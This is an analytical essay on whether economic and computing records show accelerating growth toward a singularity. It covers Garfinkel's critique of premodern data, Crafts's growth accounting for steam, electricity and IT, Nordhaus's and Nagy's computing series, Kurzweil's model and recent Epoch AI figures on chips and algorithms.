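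In Hanson's theory, a new growth mode can exist inside the old economy long before it affects total output, as a small sector that doubles much faster than everything around it. His suggestive example is the number of scientific journals, which has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took about a century to double. But he notes that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the whole economy limits them. A sector that doubles every year is therefore consistent with a coming jump in growth, but is not strong evidence for one.

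DeLong's series can also support the opposite reading. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* treats it as one long acceleration, in which the growth rate rose with each doubling of the world economy, with B between 0.5 and 0.75. On that reading, the twentieth century is the anomaly because growth fell far behind the trend.

### Garfinkel's review of the premodern data

Both readings depend on estimates of world population and output for times when nobody measured either. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined how reliable those estimates are. He tested what he called the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, which says that from the start of farming until the twentieth century, the growth rate of the world economy tended to rise in proportion to its size. He compared it with the idea that there was a single increase in the growth rate, in the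 centuries around the industrial revolution.

Garfinkel began with the population series that Kremer had used. As far as he could tell, its figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Later figures are not much more reliable. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method of one book-length dataset, which starts in 400 BCE, as "educated guess-work". Hanson's model has the same weakness because it uses DeLong's data, which reused Kremer's population figures back to 10,000 BCE.

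Even at face value, the figures gave the hypothesis little support. Garfinkel used them to estimate B, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one data point at a time. He found no B significantly above zero until about 1750, although B was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, the plausible range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. If long intervals count for more than short ones, B is above zero for most of the period. But that finding depends mostly on a single data point, for growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE, roughly when farming began. When Garfinkel removed it, he again found no evidence of acceleration until around the industrial revolution.

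Kremer's positive result came from a series that included the industrial revolution, and Garfinkel points out that almost any such series would give a positive result. If a population did not grow at all before 1700 and has grown by exactly 2% a year since, the same regression would give a B above zero, even though the growth rate changed only once.

Archaeology offers evidence that does not depend on guesses about ancient populations. Researchers radiocarbon-date remains such as human bones and charcoal, count how many fall in each period, correct for the loss of older material, and use the totals as a rough guide to population. Garfinkel looked at published series for several regions, including China. Most show a short burst of growth, which the archaeologists often link to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or falling population. In the millennia that contain these bursts,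 population grew at about the rate that standard estimates give for 1 to 1500 CE.

This is weak evidence against a growth rate that kept rising. But Garfinkel took the patterns from published graphs and summary figures without running his own statistics, and he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series are useless for this purpose. He also conceded that we can probably learn nothing about growth from a third kind of data, genetics. Geneticists measure an "effective population size" that can fall while the real population is rising, for instance when a tribe with better farming wipes out another.

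Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly increased around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this increase was part of an older hyperbolic trend. He concluded that a one-off transition fits at least as well. Above all, he thinks people know very little about how fast the premodern economy grew.

### The replies

In a comment on Garfinkel's review, Roodman objected to the test, pointing out that any B above zero produces accelerating growth and a singularity at a finite date, so evidence against B = 1 is not evidence against a singularity. Garfinkel agreed. His regression gives a range for B of −0.2 to 0.5, which includes steady exponential growth (B = 0) but also almost reaches 0.55, Roodman's own estimate for output. The premodern figures are too weak to distinguish steady exponential growth from the acceleration Roodman estimated.

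Roodman also complained that hardly anyone in this field states how a model's errors should behave. If a modeller can blame every miss on random error, any curve can be said to fit the data. Assuming that errors are independent makes a model testable, because a curve that is too low ten times in a row is then probably wrong. Roodman's own model had this problem with nineteenth-century growth, and he told Garfinkel that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

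The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended smooth acceleration more firmly. He argued that a model with three separate growth rates should fit the past better than Roodman's even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable numbers. In his view, people take it seriously only because of the traditional story of two great revolutions, which is no more reliable than the population figures Garfinkel had dismissed. He added that the growth rate kept rising in the centuries after 1500, where the data are best, and that a series of constant rates fits this period "terribly".

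Christiano also argued that population growth sped up between the start of farming and industrialization. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have multiplied it about 13,000 times over the preceding 10,000 years, far more than anyone thinks possible, so growth must have been slower then. Christiano granted that this conclusion is sensitive to the estimate for the year 1. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible.

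Garfinkel answered the argument about the years after 1500 by saying that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a clean switch between two exponentials, especially when it spreads unevenly across the world. After Europeans reached the Americas, potatoes and maize spread to Europe and Asia and let farmers use land that suited neither wheat nor rice. This historical accident would have made population surge even if growth had no tendency to accelerate.

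Garfinkel's own preference for a single transition comes mostly from what economic historians say about Britain. In Robert Allen's account, a trade boom raised English wages, and high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour. Inventions began to lead to further inventions only after that. Garfinkel finds it hard to reconcile such local events with a theory in which population drives progress. China had roughly thirty times Britain's population and was about as advanced, yet historians think its technology barely improved in the same period. Christiano treats such differences as noise, because a model that covers ten thousand years can easily be wrong by a few centuries, and China might have industrialised later on its own.

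This dispute stems from a disagreement about which centuries are informative. Christiano expects growth to speed up once every few doublings of the economy. If so, thousands of years of slow growth contain few opportunities for acceleration, and the last five centuries provide much of the evidence. Garfinkel's regressions treat ancient observations the same as recent ones. More data would help but wouldn't settle the whole dispute, because part of it is about what to expect before looking at any data.

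The exchange therefore doesn't settle whether growth accelerated between the first farmers and about 1500. It does show that the long record is weak evidence that a singularity is already underway. Christiano acknowledges that the slow growth of recent decades is a problem for smooth acceleration, and that it is unexpected under Hanson's model too.

Neither reading rules out another acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that a history of jumps still makes explosive growth this century plausible, though it supports that conclusion somewhat less than a history of continuous acceleration would. Garfinkel says two past jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%. That estimate doesn't specify when the next jump would happen, so it gives no particular reason to think one has started.

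### Britain's slow industrial revolution

If a jump had begun, economic statistics might not show it for a long time. Even in retrospect, the start of the industrial revolution is hard to date. Textbooks often date it to about 1760. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) dates it to 1700, when world output reached the level above which the yearly figures best fit a power law. This date is only a rough indication, because the method treats each year's output as a separate draw from a distribution, although it depends heavily on the year before.

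Nobody published national accounts at the time, and historians have since changed their minds about what the accounts would have contained. Older estimates by Charles Feinstein had total factor productivity (TFP) in Britain growing by 0.2% a year before 1800 and then by 1.3% a year until 1830, a sudden surge that matched the popular picture. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley recalculated output and found much slower growth. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, gives the revised figures, in percentage points a year:

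| Period | From TFP | From labour | From capital | Total growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | 0.0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1780–1831 | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 1831–1873 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.4 |

Pol Antràs and Hans-Joachim Voth independently calculated TFP growth from wages, rents and profits and got similar results, including growth of 0.5% a year between 1801 and 1831. Accurate measurements of the British economy in 1830, sixty years after the famous inventions, would have shown productivity growing by less than 1% a year.

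The main reason is that the new industries were small. Cotton mills improved very fast, but most people worked in trades that hardly changed. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review, the economic historian Anton Howes argued similarly that even a major improvement to manufacturing in 1300 would barely have affected total output, because most of the economy was agriculture. He said major improvements in agriculture barely affect total output today because agriculture is now a small part of the economy.

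Technology mattered even though growth was slow. Between 1780 and 1860 output per worker rose by 0.78% a year, and Crafts attributes 0.46 percentage points of that to a few modernised sectors: cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways. Productivity growth was just under half a point faster than before 1780, about the same as those sectors' contribution, so invention can account for the whole of this modest acceleration. Output per worker rose while the labour force was growing by 1.22% a year, which in earlier centuries would have pushed living standards down.

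### Steam, electricity and computers

Economists call steam power, electricity and information technology general purpose technologies, meaning they start crude, improve greatly and are eventually used almost everywhere. Growth accounting can estimate how much each one added to output per worker. A technology raises output per worker when workers have more of it, and this effect equals the growth of the equipment per worker multiplied by the equipment's share of national income. It also raises output per worker when producers learn to supply it more cheaply.

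*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2003) applied this method to Britain. Between 1760 and 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but income from steam engines made up only 0.1% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.004 percentage points of growth a year. Cheaper steam power added another 0.005, for a total of about 0.01. The next table compares this with later periods and technologies. The figures for electricity come from Crafts's 2002 paper, and those for computers, software and telecommunications come from work by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel that Crafts used for comparison.

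| Technology | Period | Contribution to growth of output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.54 |
| Information technology, US | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam still supplied no more power to the British economy than water did. Water was cheaper for most users. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and the price fell to £8 by 1870 only after engineers learned to build safe high-pressure engines. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) places the peak of steam's contribution to growth about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Even at its peak, steam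 added less than half a percentage point to annual growth, and railways supplied more than half of that contribution.

The first commercial power stations opened in the 1880s, but the large gains in American productivity from electricity came about forty years later, in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David drew attention to this delay in 1990. Factories built for steam had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, and replacing the engine with an electric motor changed little. The gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory around the work. Crafts's figure of 0.54 points for electricity includes 0.24 for such side benefits, which he did not estimate for steam or information technology. Without them, electricity contributed 0.30 points, less than steam in its best decades.

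In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts argues that computers contributed a lot quite early compared with steam and electricity, and that the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon. Part of the gap between computers and steam comes from measurement, since American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 percentage points to the figure for computers, which is not enough to reverse the ranking.

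But a technology can contribute a large share of growth without making the economy grow faster. Information technology supplied half of the growth in American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, yet output per worker grew by only 1.36% a year. The growth accounts also don't measure what would have happened without computers, when businesses would have invested some of the money in something else. A boost can also be followed by a slump. Crafts (2019) found that British output per hour at the end of 2018 was only 2% above its 2007 peak, and that it would have been 22% higher if the earlier trend had continued.

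### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer a more recent explanation for the delays, the productivity J-curve, in which part of the lag is a measurement error. To use a new general purpose technology well, a company has to retrain staff, reorganise its work and develop new products. Statisticians count the cost of all this, but they mostly do not count the result as an asset the way they would count a new building.

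Suppose a company with 100 employees assigns ten of them for a year to redesign its procedures around a new machine. Sales fall by a tenth and the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the new procedures are valuable. A few years later the company sells more with the same staff and equipment, and productivity appears to jump. The statistics understate productivity growth while uncounted investment is rising quickly, and overstate it later, when the company benefits from work it has already paid for. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, tracing a J-shaped curve.

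The J-curve fits the history of electricity, where redesigning factories was the expensive part. The steam figures cannot confirm or refute it, because Crafts's method covers only the engines and railways themselves, not the cost of reorganisation. The J-curve is a risky defence of the claim that a take-off has begun, because weak productivity growth could mean that companies are investing now for later gains from AI, or that AI is not doing much for them. Telling these apart requires direct evidence that companies are spending heavily on reorganisation and, eventually, the upswing in productivity itself. If measured productivity rises soon after a technology arrives, the J-curve cannot explain why it has not risen more.

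The delay before a new technology noticeably raised growth shortened from about eighty years for steam to forty for electricity and less for computers. AI may well continue the pattern, since it runs on computers and networks that people already own, but three cases are weak evidence for how long its delay will be. Even after the delay, each earlier technology added less than two percentage points a year to growth, under a tenth of what Nordhaus's threshold requires.

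### The singularity as a past event

Some writers argue that the singularity has already happened and is over. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that it was the industrial revolution and "was over by the close of 1918". He argues that this period had every feature people expect of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, and nobody could foresee where it would lead. Daily life, the natural world and society changed beyond recognition. Railways and telegraphs abolished old limits of distance and time. People also built markets and bureaucracies, which are vast inhuman systems that process information and control human beings.

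DeLong, whose output series Hanson used, also places the singularity in the past. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, DeLong (2013) argues that before 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. Since then, he argues, people in rich countries have largely stopped farming, spinning and digging, and now teach, heal and entertain one another. In an introduction he added when he reposted the essay, he dates the rupture to 1776–1914 and doubts that people will see another change so deep and so fast. Hanson expects a further jump, but in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he also describes both the adoption of farming and the industrial revolution as singularities.

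How well the position holds up depends on the definition of a singularity. The industrial revolution was not a mathematical singularity, because nothing became infinite, but no past event could have met that definition. It was also not the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, because people designed the machines, and Shalizi says that the markets and bureaucracies he describes are not intelligent in the way people are.

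The transition partly fits Vinge's definition of a singularity as a point beyond which prediction fails. Nobody in 1700 could have described life in 1918. But Hanson's four-exponential model, fitted only to data up to 1900, came within about 5% of world output in 2000. This was not a true forecast, because Hanson chose the model's form already knowing how output had grown over the whole century. Still, the result suggests that after the transition, output growth was far more regular than changes in how people lived.

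The industrial revolution most closely fits the economic definition of a singularity, which is a sharp and lasting jump in growth driven by machines. The jump has lasted. In Hanson's figures, the world economy's doubling time fell from about 900 years to about 15, so growth became about sixty times as fast. That is a much larger proportional change than a rise from today's 3% a year to the 20% Nordhaus requires, which would be about sevenfold. But the industrial revolution falls far short of the 20% level itself, since Britain grew by no more than 2.4% a year in the periods Crafts examined.

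Whether the jump was sharp also depends on the time scale. It was quick compared with the 900 years a farming economy took to double, but it lasted longer than a human lifetime, so people had time to adapt. The role of machines is less clear than Shalizi's account suggests. Crafts thinks it is a mistake to explain nineteenth-century British growth mainly by steam, although the wider group of modernised industries mattered more than steam alone.

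DeLong also treats the transformation as unfinished. In 2013, he estimated that at least a quarter of the world's people still lived lives hard to distinguish from those of their pre-industrial ancestors. As they industrialise, world growth could rise for a while without any new acceleration in the richest countries.

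## Records of computing power since the nineteenth century

Estimates of ancient economic output are mostly guesswork, but engineers have timed computers on standard tasks since the 1940s, and the improvement is far larger than anything in the economic record. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the singularity movement of the 1980s and 1990s partly to these hardware trends. Computing power has certainly grown fast, but it is harder to establish whether its growth rate has kept rising.

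### What counts as computing power

A record of computing power can track how many operations a machine performs per second, what an operation costs, or the total capacity of all the machines in the world, and these measures can show different rates of progress. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compares the typical machines of each decade. Progress in the 1980s appears to nearly stop when measured by speed but continues when measured by cost. Typical machines of that decade were only about twice as fast as those of the 1970s, probably because small personal computers had come onto the market, but computing on them cost about a twelfth as much.

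The measured growth rate also depends on what counts as an operation. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, the number of simple instructions per second that a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, or 58% a year. For floating-point operations, the arithmetic that scientific programs use, a tenfold gain took about 7.7 years, or 35% a year.

Some measures stopped growing exponentially. Muehlhauser and Rieber show in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* that processor clock speed fell below its exponential trend in 2004. Manufacturers then put several processors on each chip, so transistors per chip and computing per dollar kept growing.

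Total computing capacity depends on budgets as well as engineering. It doubles if chips become twice as good or if companies buy twice as many of the same chips.

### From clerks to computers

Nordhaus compared 253 devices with a person using pencil and paper, whose speed is defined as one unit of computation per second. Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds works at about that speed. A million units would take that person 278 hours and cost about $458 at 2006 prices. For machines, Nordhaus counted the cost of owning and running them, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year.

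Clerks are a sensible starting point because fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the calculator industry took off in the 1870s. In 1909 the manufacturer Burroughs reported that a clerk with one of its adding machines took a minute and a half to add a column that took nine minutes by hand. Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so Nordhaus compared addition times for that period and used tests with a broader range of tasks for later machines. To check that these changes had not distorted the index, he had a personal computer do plain additions and multiplications. It did them 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times according to the index.

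| Typical machine | Speed (pencil and paper = 1) | Cost of a million units (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Pencil and paper | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–1949 | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1960–1969 | 2.9 million | 0.03 |
| 1980–1989 | 150 million | 0.00005 |
| 2000–2006 | 840 billion | 0.0000000001 |

Mechanical calculators cut the cost of computing only about fivefold. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2001), an earlier version of the study, put the total gain in the century before the Second World War at perhaps tenfold. The trend is statistically estimated to have broken in 1944, as electronic machines were arriving. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, and Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940. But computing later improved by a factor of many billions,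 so a threefold error does not put the break in doubt.

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (Nordhaus, 2017) extended the series to 2014 and reported that the cost of computing had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940. The accompanying chart fits this figure only if it means that a dollar bought 53% more computing each year, which is a fall in cost of about 35% a year. At that rate, computing became roughly 50 trillion times cheaper over the 74 years. A literal 53% annual fall would have made it about a trillion trillion times cheaper, far more than the chart shows.

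Computing power per dollar has grown fast since the war, but its growth rate has not risen steadily. The 2007 study's estimates imply growth of 57% a year in the decade after 1945 and 24% a year in the decade after 1975. In the decade after 1985, computing power per dollar more than doubled every year, and then growth slowed to 84% a year. Nordhaus thought that progress in chips might have slowed again in the last decade of the longer series, but that cloud computing, better software and machines working in parallel had made up for it. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, took new types of chip and cloud services into account and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

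### Six records tested against four curves

The most careful test for acceleration is *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011). It uses a database that the engineers Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee assembled on storing information, sending it and calculating with it. The database has six series, two for each task, measuring performance and performance per dollar. Five of them reach back to the nineteenth century. Storage runs from punch cards to optical disks, transmission from single cables to optical fibre, and calculation from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-breaking points, so that they did not have to follow every technology.

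Koh and Magee had concluded that all six trends were roughly exponential. They had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of performance and treated each point's error as independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues found that the data violated both assumptions. They allowed the errors of points close in time to resemble each other and fitted a more flexible curve:

y^λ = 1 + λ(α + βt)

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the curve's level and slope. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes exponential. When λ is negative, y^λ falls in a straight line to zero, so the curve is the hyperbola described earlier, with B = −λ. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, which means that doubling times shrank. The dates at which the curves reached infinity were too uncertain to be of any use.

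Nagy and colleagues compared the hyperbola with two other curves that grow faster than an exponential. They scored each curve on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for each extra adjustable parameter.

| Curve | Growth rate | Reaches infinity? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | No | Rejected for all six series |
| Hyperbola | Rises with performance | Yes | Beats the exponential in all six |
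| Two joined exponentials | Changes once | No | Scores better than the hyperbola in five |
| Double exponential | Rises exponentially | No | Scores worse than the hyperbola in four |

The differences among the last three were too small to show which was best. The study therefore shows that computing, storage and bandwidth improved faster at the end of the record than at the beginning, but not whether the growth rate rose continuously or jumped once. Garfinkel's review of population history had the same problem.

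Nagy and colleagues doubted that the trends could last. Hyperbolic growth would have to break down before the date when it would become infinite, and costs might stop it sooner. They cited an estimate that the price of a chip factory was doubling every three years. They also warned that curves that fit past data well may predict badly. That warning also applies to the two joined exponentials, because a trend that has changed once can change again.

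They also offered a possible mechanism, in which an innovation arrives only when the last of many independent requirements is met. The probability distribution of the latest of many random dates usually takes one of three standard forms, which correspond to slower-than-exponential, exponential and hyperbolic growth. The mechanism allows all three, so it does not explain why growth in the data was faster than exponential.

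### Kurzweil's derivation

Ray Kurzweil tried to explain why growth in computing should accelerate. He set out the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a given amount of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He starts by making computing power proportional to knowledge:

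V = c₁·W

The next equation says that computers help people to learn, so knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂·V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W. Knowledge then grows at the constant rate c₁c₂, which is ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and lets them grow exponentially:

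N = c₃·e^(c₄t)

He then makes the growth of knowledge proportional to resources as well as computing power:

dW/dt = c₂·N·V = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W

The growth rate of knowledge is now c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a double exponential:

W = W₀·exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)]

All of the acceleration comes from the equation for N, in which Kurzweil assumes that resources grow exponentially. The model does not explain why they should or for how long. The first two equations are also assumptions, and they rule out, for example, the possibility that each advance in chip design takes more knowledge than the last.

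Kurzweil's own account of the data provides a test of the model. The model makes the growth rate proportional to resources, N, so doubling resources should double the growth rate. He reports that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by about 2005, so the growth rate roughly tripled. But spending on computing machines grew far more than threefold. Nordhaus counts only about 910,000 calculating devices manufactured in all of history up to 1920. Even at $10,000 each in today's money, they would have cost about $9 billion in total. Kurzweil put the resources available for computation in 2005 at about a trillion dollars a year. If the model is right that resources speed up progress, their effect must weaken greatly as they grow.

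Kurzweil also derives the same curve from dW/dt = W + W·log W. The logarithm represents a network effect, in which each user benefits as the network grows, but less than proportionally. This is the A·log A form described earlier. Kurzweil chose it over forms that reach infinity, so the absence of a mathematical singularity is also an assumption.

### Chips, training runs and total capacity up to 2026

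The newest figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. The table combines Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) with its estimate of total capacity.

| Measure | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips sold | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 |
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| New AI chip capacity sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
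| Total AI chip capacity | 3.3-fold | Since 2022 |

Epoch AI adds up different AI chips by converting each into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents.

None of these series is clearly accelerating. Training compute has grown at a steady exponential rate since 2020. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to that rate.

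Chip performance per dollar matters most for comparison with the long record. Epoch AI estimates that it grows by 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66%. That range includes Nordhaus's 53% average for 1940–2014 but is well below the rates he found after 1985. Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets, while Nordhaus used tests of whole computers, so a small difference between their growth rates would mean little. Growth was also uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Data from 2025 alone would therefore suggest a dramatic acceleration.

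These figures also test Kurzweil's double exponential. The curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines predicted that by around 2023, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. In early 2023, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 7 × 10^13 eight-bit operations per second at peak speed, so the forecast was more than a hundred times too high. The gap has widened since, because on his curve computing per dollar more than doubles every year in the 2020s, much faster than the growth Epoch AI measured.

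Most of the recent growth in computing capacity comes from higher spending. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, or four doublings, from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025. Over the same period, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or 1.3 doublings. Spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth in computing power sold. The split is similar for training runs, where computing use grows fivefold a year and cost grows 3.5-fold, so computing per dollar grows about 1.4-fold.

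Individual companies are increasing their spending even faster. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also reports testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Such growth cannot last long, because if OpenAI's spending tripled every year, it would pass $100 trillion in 2033, roughly the output of the world economy. Computing capacity could keep growing at today's pace only if chips improved much faster or the economy grew much faster.

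### Better algorithms

Hardware records leave out improvements in how people use the hardware. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) tracked how much computing it took to train an image classifier to the standard of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system. By 2019 it took 44 times less computing. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year, and these gains multiply with those from better chips.

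Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a broader estimate. They first put 179 AI models and 38 tests on a single scale, on which a model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. This lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then related a model's capability C to the number of operations F used to train it:

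C = k·log F + b

The parameter k measures how much capability increases with extra computing, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within each family share a training recipe, so any difference in their capability should come from computing. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

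The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. One LLaMA family alone implies a fourfold gain each year and another a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The increase from 1.7-fold to sixfold is therefore poor evidence of acceleration, especially since the earlier figure comes from a single image task.

By these central estimates, algorithms contributed slightly more than computing to recent progress. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and that algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. But k is so uncertain that algorithms could have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so computing may have contributed more. Higher spending may also have indirectly produced some of the gain from algorithms, since researchers need computing power to try out ideas.

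Capability is the only recent series that has sped up markedly. On Epoch AI's capability index, which uses the same method as Ho and colleagues, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues dated a break in the trend to April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

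Capability on this scale rises with the logarithm of computing, so a straight line means that computing and algorithms combined are growing exponentially. The frontier has followed a straight line since the break. The data therefore look like one exponential followed by a faster one. The speedup might be the first step of a longer acceleration or the one-time effect of a new training method.

### S-curves, selected data and changes of technology

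Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who wrote an essay called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen", argues that growth in any competitive process follows a logistic curve, or S-curve. It starts out almost exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. If M is the ceiling and r the initial growth rate, then

growth rate of y = r·(1 − y/M)

When y is at 1% of its ceiling, its growth rate is still 99% of the initial rate, so early data give almost no information about where the ceiling is. When the growth rate has halved, y is at half the ceiling and has only one doubling left. Even a long record of exponential growth therefore cannot rule out a levelling-off soon afterwards.

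Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve. As Fisher and Severini explain, he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off, and that this "cascade of S-curves" adds up to lasting exponential growth. The history of computing partly supports him, since vacuum tubes replaced relays, transistors replaced tubes, and microprocessors replaced separate transistors. A single logistic curve also cannot produce the shrinking doubling times that Nagy and colleagues found, because its percentage growth rate always falls.

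But a successor technology does not always arrive on time. Muehlhauser and Rieber give the example of DRAM, the main memory of most computers. For twenty years manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a DRAM chip every three years. From 1998 capacity only doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once. Hard disk prices fell exponentially for about thirty years, until floods in Thailand in 2011 destroyed some of the factories. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. The cascade describes the most successful cases, and it doesn't show that another technology must follow.

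A related complaint is that believers choose their data. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists the sources for Kurzweil's best-known chart, which include hobbyists' online chronologies and a magazine article. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the sources for a later version or tell whether Kurzweil had adjusted it for inflation. A writer can also be selective by changing the measure, such as by switching from clock speed to cost once clock speed stalls. Muehlhauser and Rieber consider cost a perfectly reasonable choice, since buyers care about how much computing they get for their money.

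Nordhaus published his full list of machines, and Nagy and colleagues applied a fixed rule to a database that others had compiled. Both found much faster progress in recent decades than in the nineteenth century, so poor data probably do not explain this main pattern. Kurzweil's dispute with the researcher Ilkka Tuomi was partly about wording. Tuomi denied that computing had grown exponentially in the strict sense, meaning at a constant rate, and Kurzweil answered as though Tuomi had said that computers had barely improved.

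A more serious possibility is that a change of technology looks like acceleration. Suppose that mechanical calculators improved by 2% a year and electronic computers by 50%. A smooth curve through both would bend upwards, and the growth rate would appear to rise continuously even though it had changed only once. Nordhaus's break in 1944 is consistent with this, as is Nagy and colleagues' finding that two joined exponentials scored well. Nagy and colleagues were cautious about such breaks, however, and quoted the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell almost any story by choosing where to divide a trend. To limit that bias, they let the data determine the date of the break.

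Kurzweil could answer that the move from gears to electronics is an example of accelerating progress, and that another such move may follow. The electronic era alone provides a test, because it has included several changes of technology. If each new technology improved faster than the last, growth in computing per dollar should have risen from one to the next. Growth did rise sharply after 1985, but it had fallen for decades before then, and today's 49% is lower than the 57% of the decade after 1945.

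## Records of the growth of knowledge

In Kurzweil's equations, knowledge grows along with computing power. Engineers can measure computing power by testing computers on a standard task, but nobody can measure knowledge this way. Researchers instead count things that people produce along with knowledge, such as scientific papers, patents, stored bits or higher-yielding crops.

### What the counts measure

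Counts of papers and patents, the volume of stored data, and measures of product improvement can all grow faster than knowledge. A scientist who spreads one finding over three papers adds three to the count. A company may file more patents because its rivals do. A video of a lecture takes far more storage than a transcript. Product improvements, such as more bushels of corn per acre, come closest to measuring useful ideas, but yields also depend on whether farmers buy the new seed. Bornmann and Mutz (2014), in *Growth rates of modern science*, doubted that an increase in numbers necessarily means an increase in "actionable knowledge".

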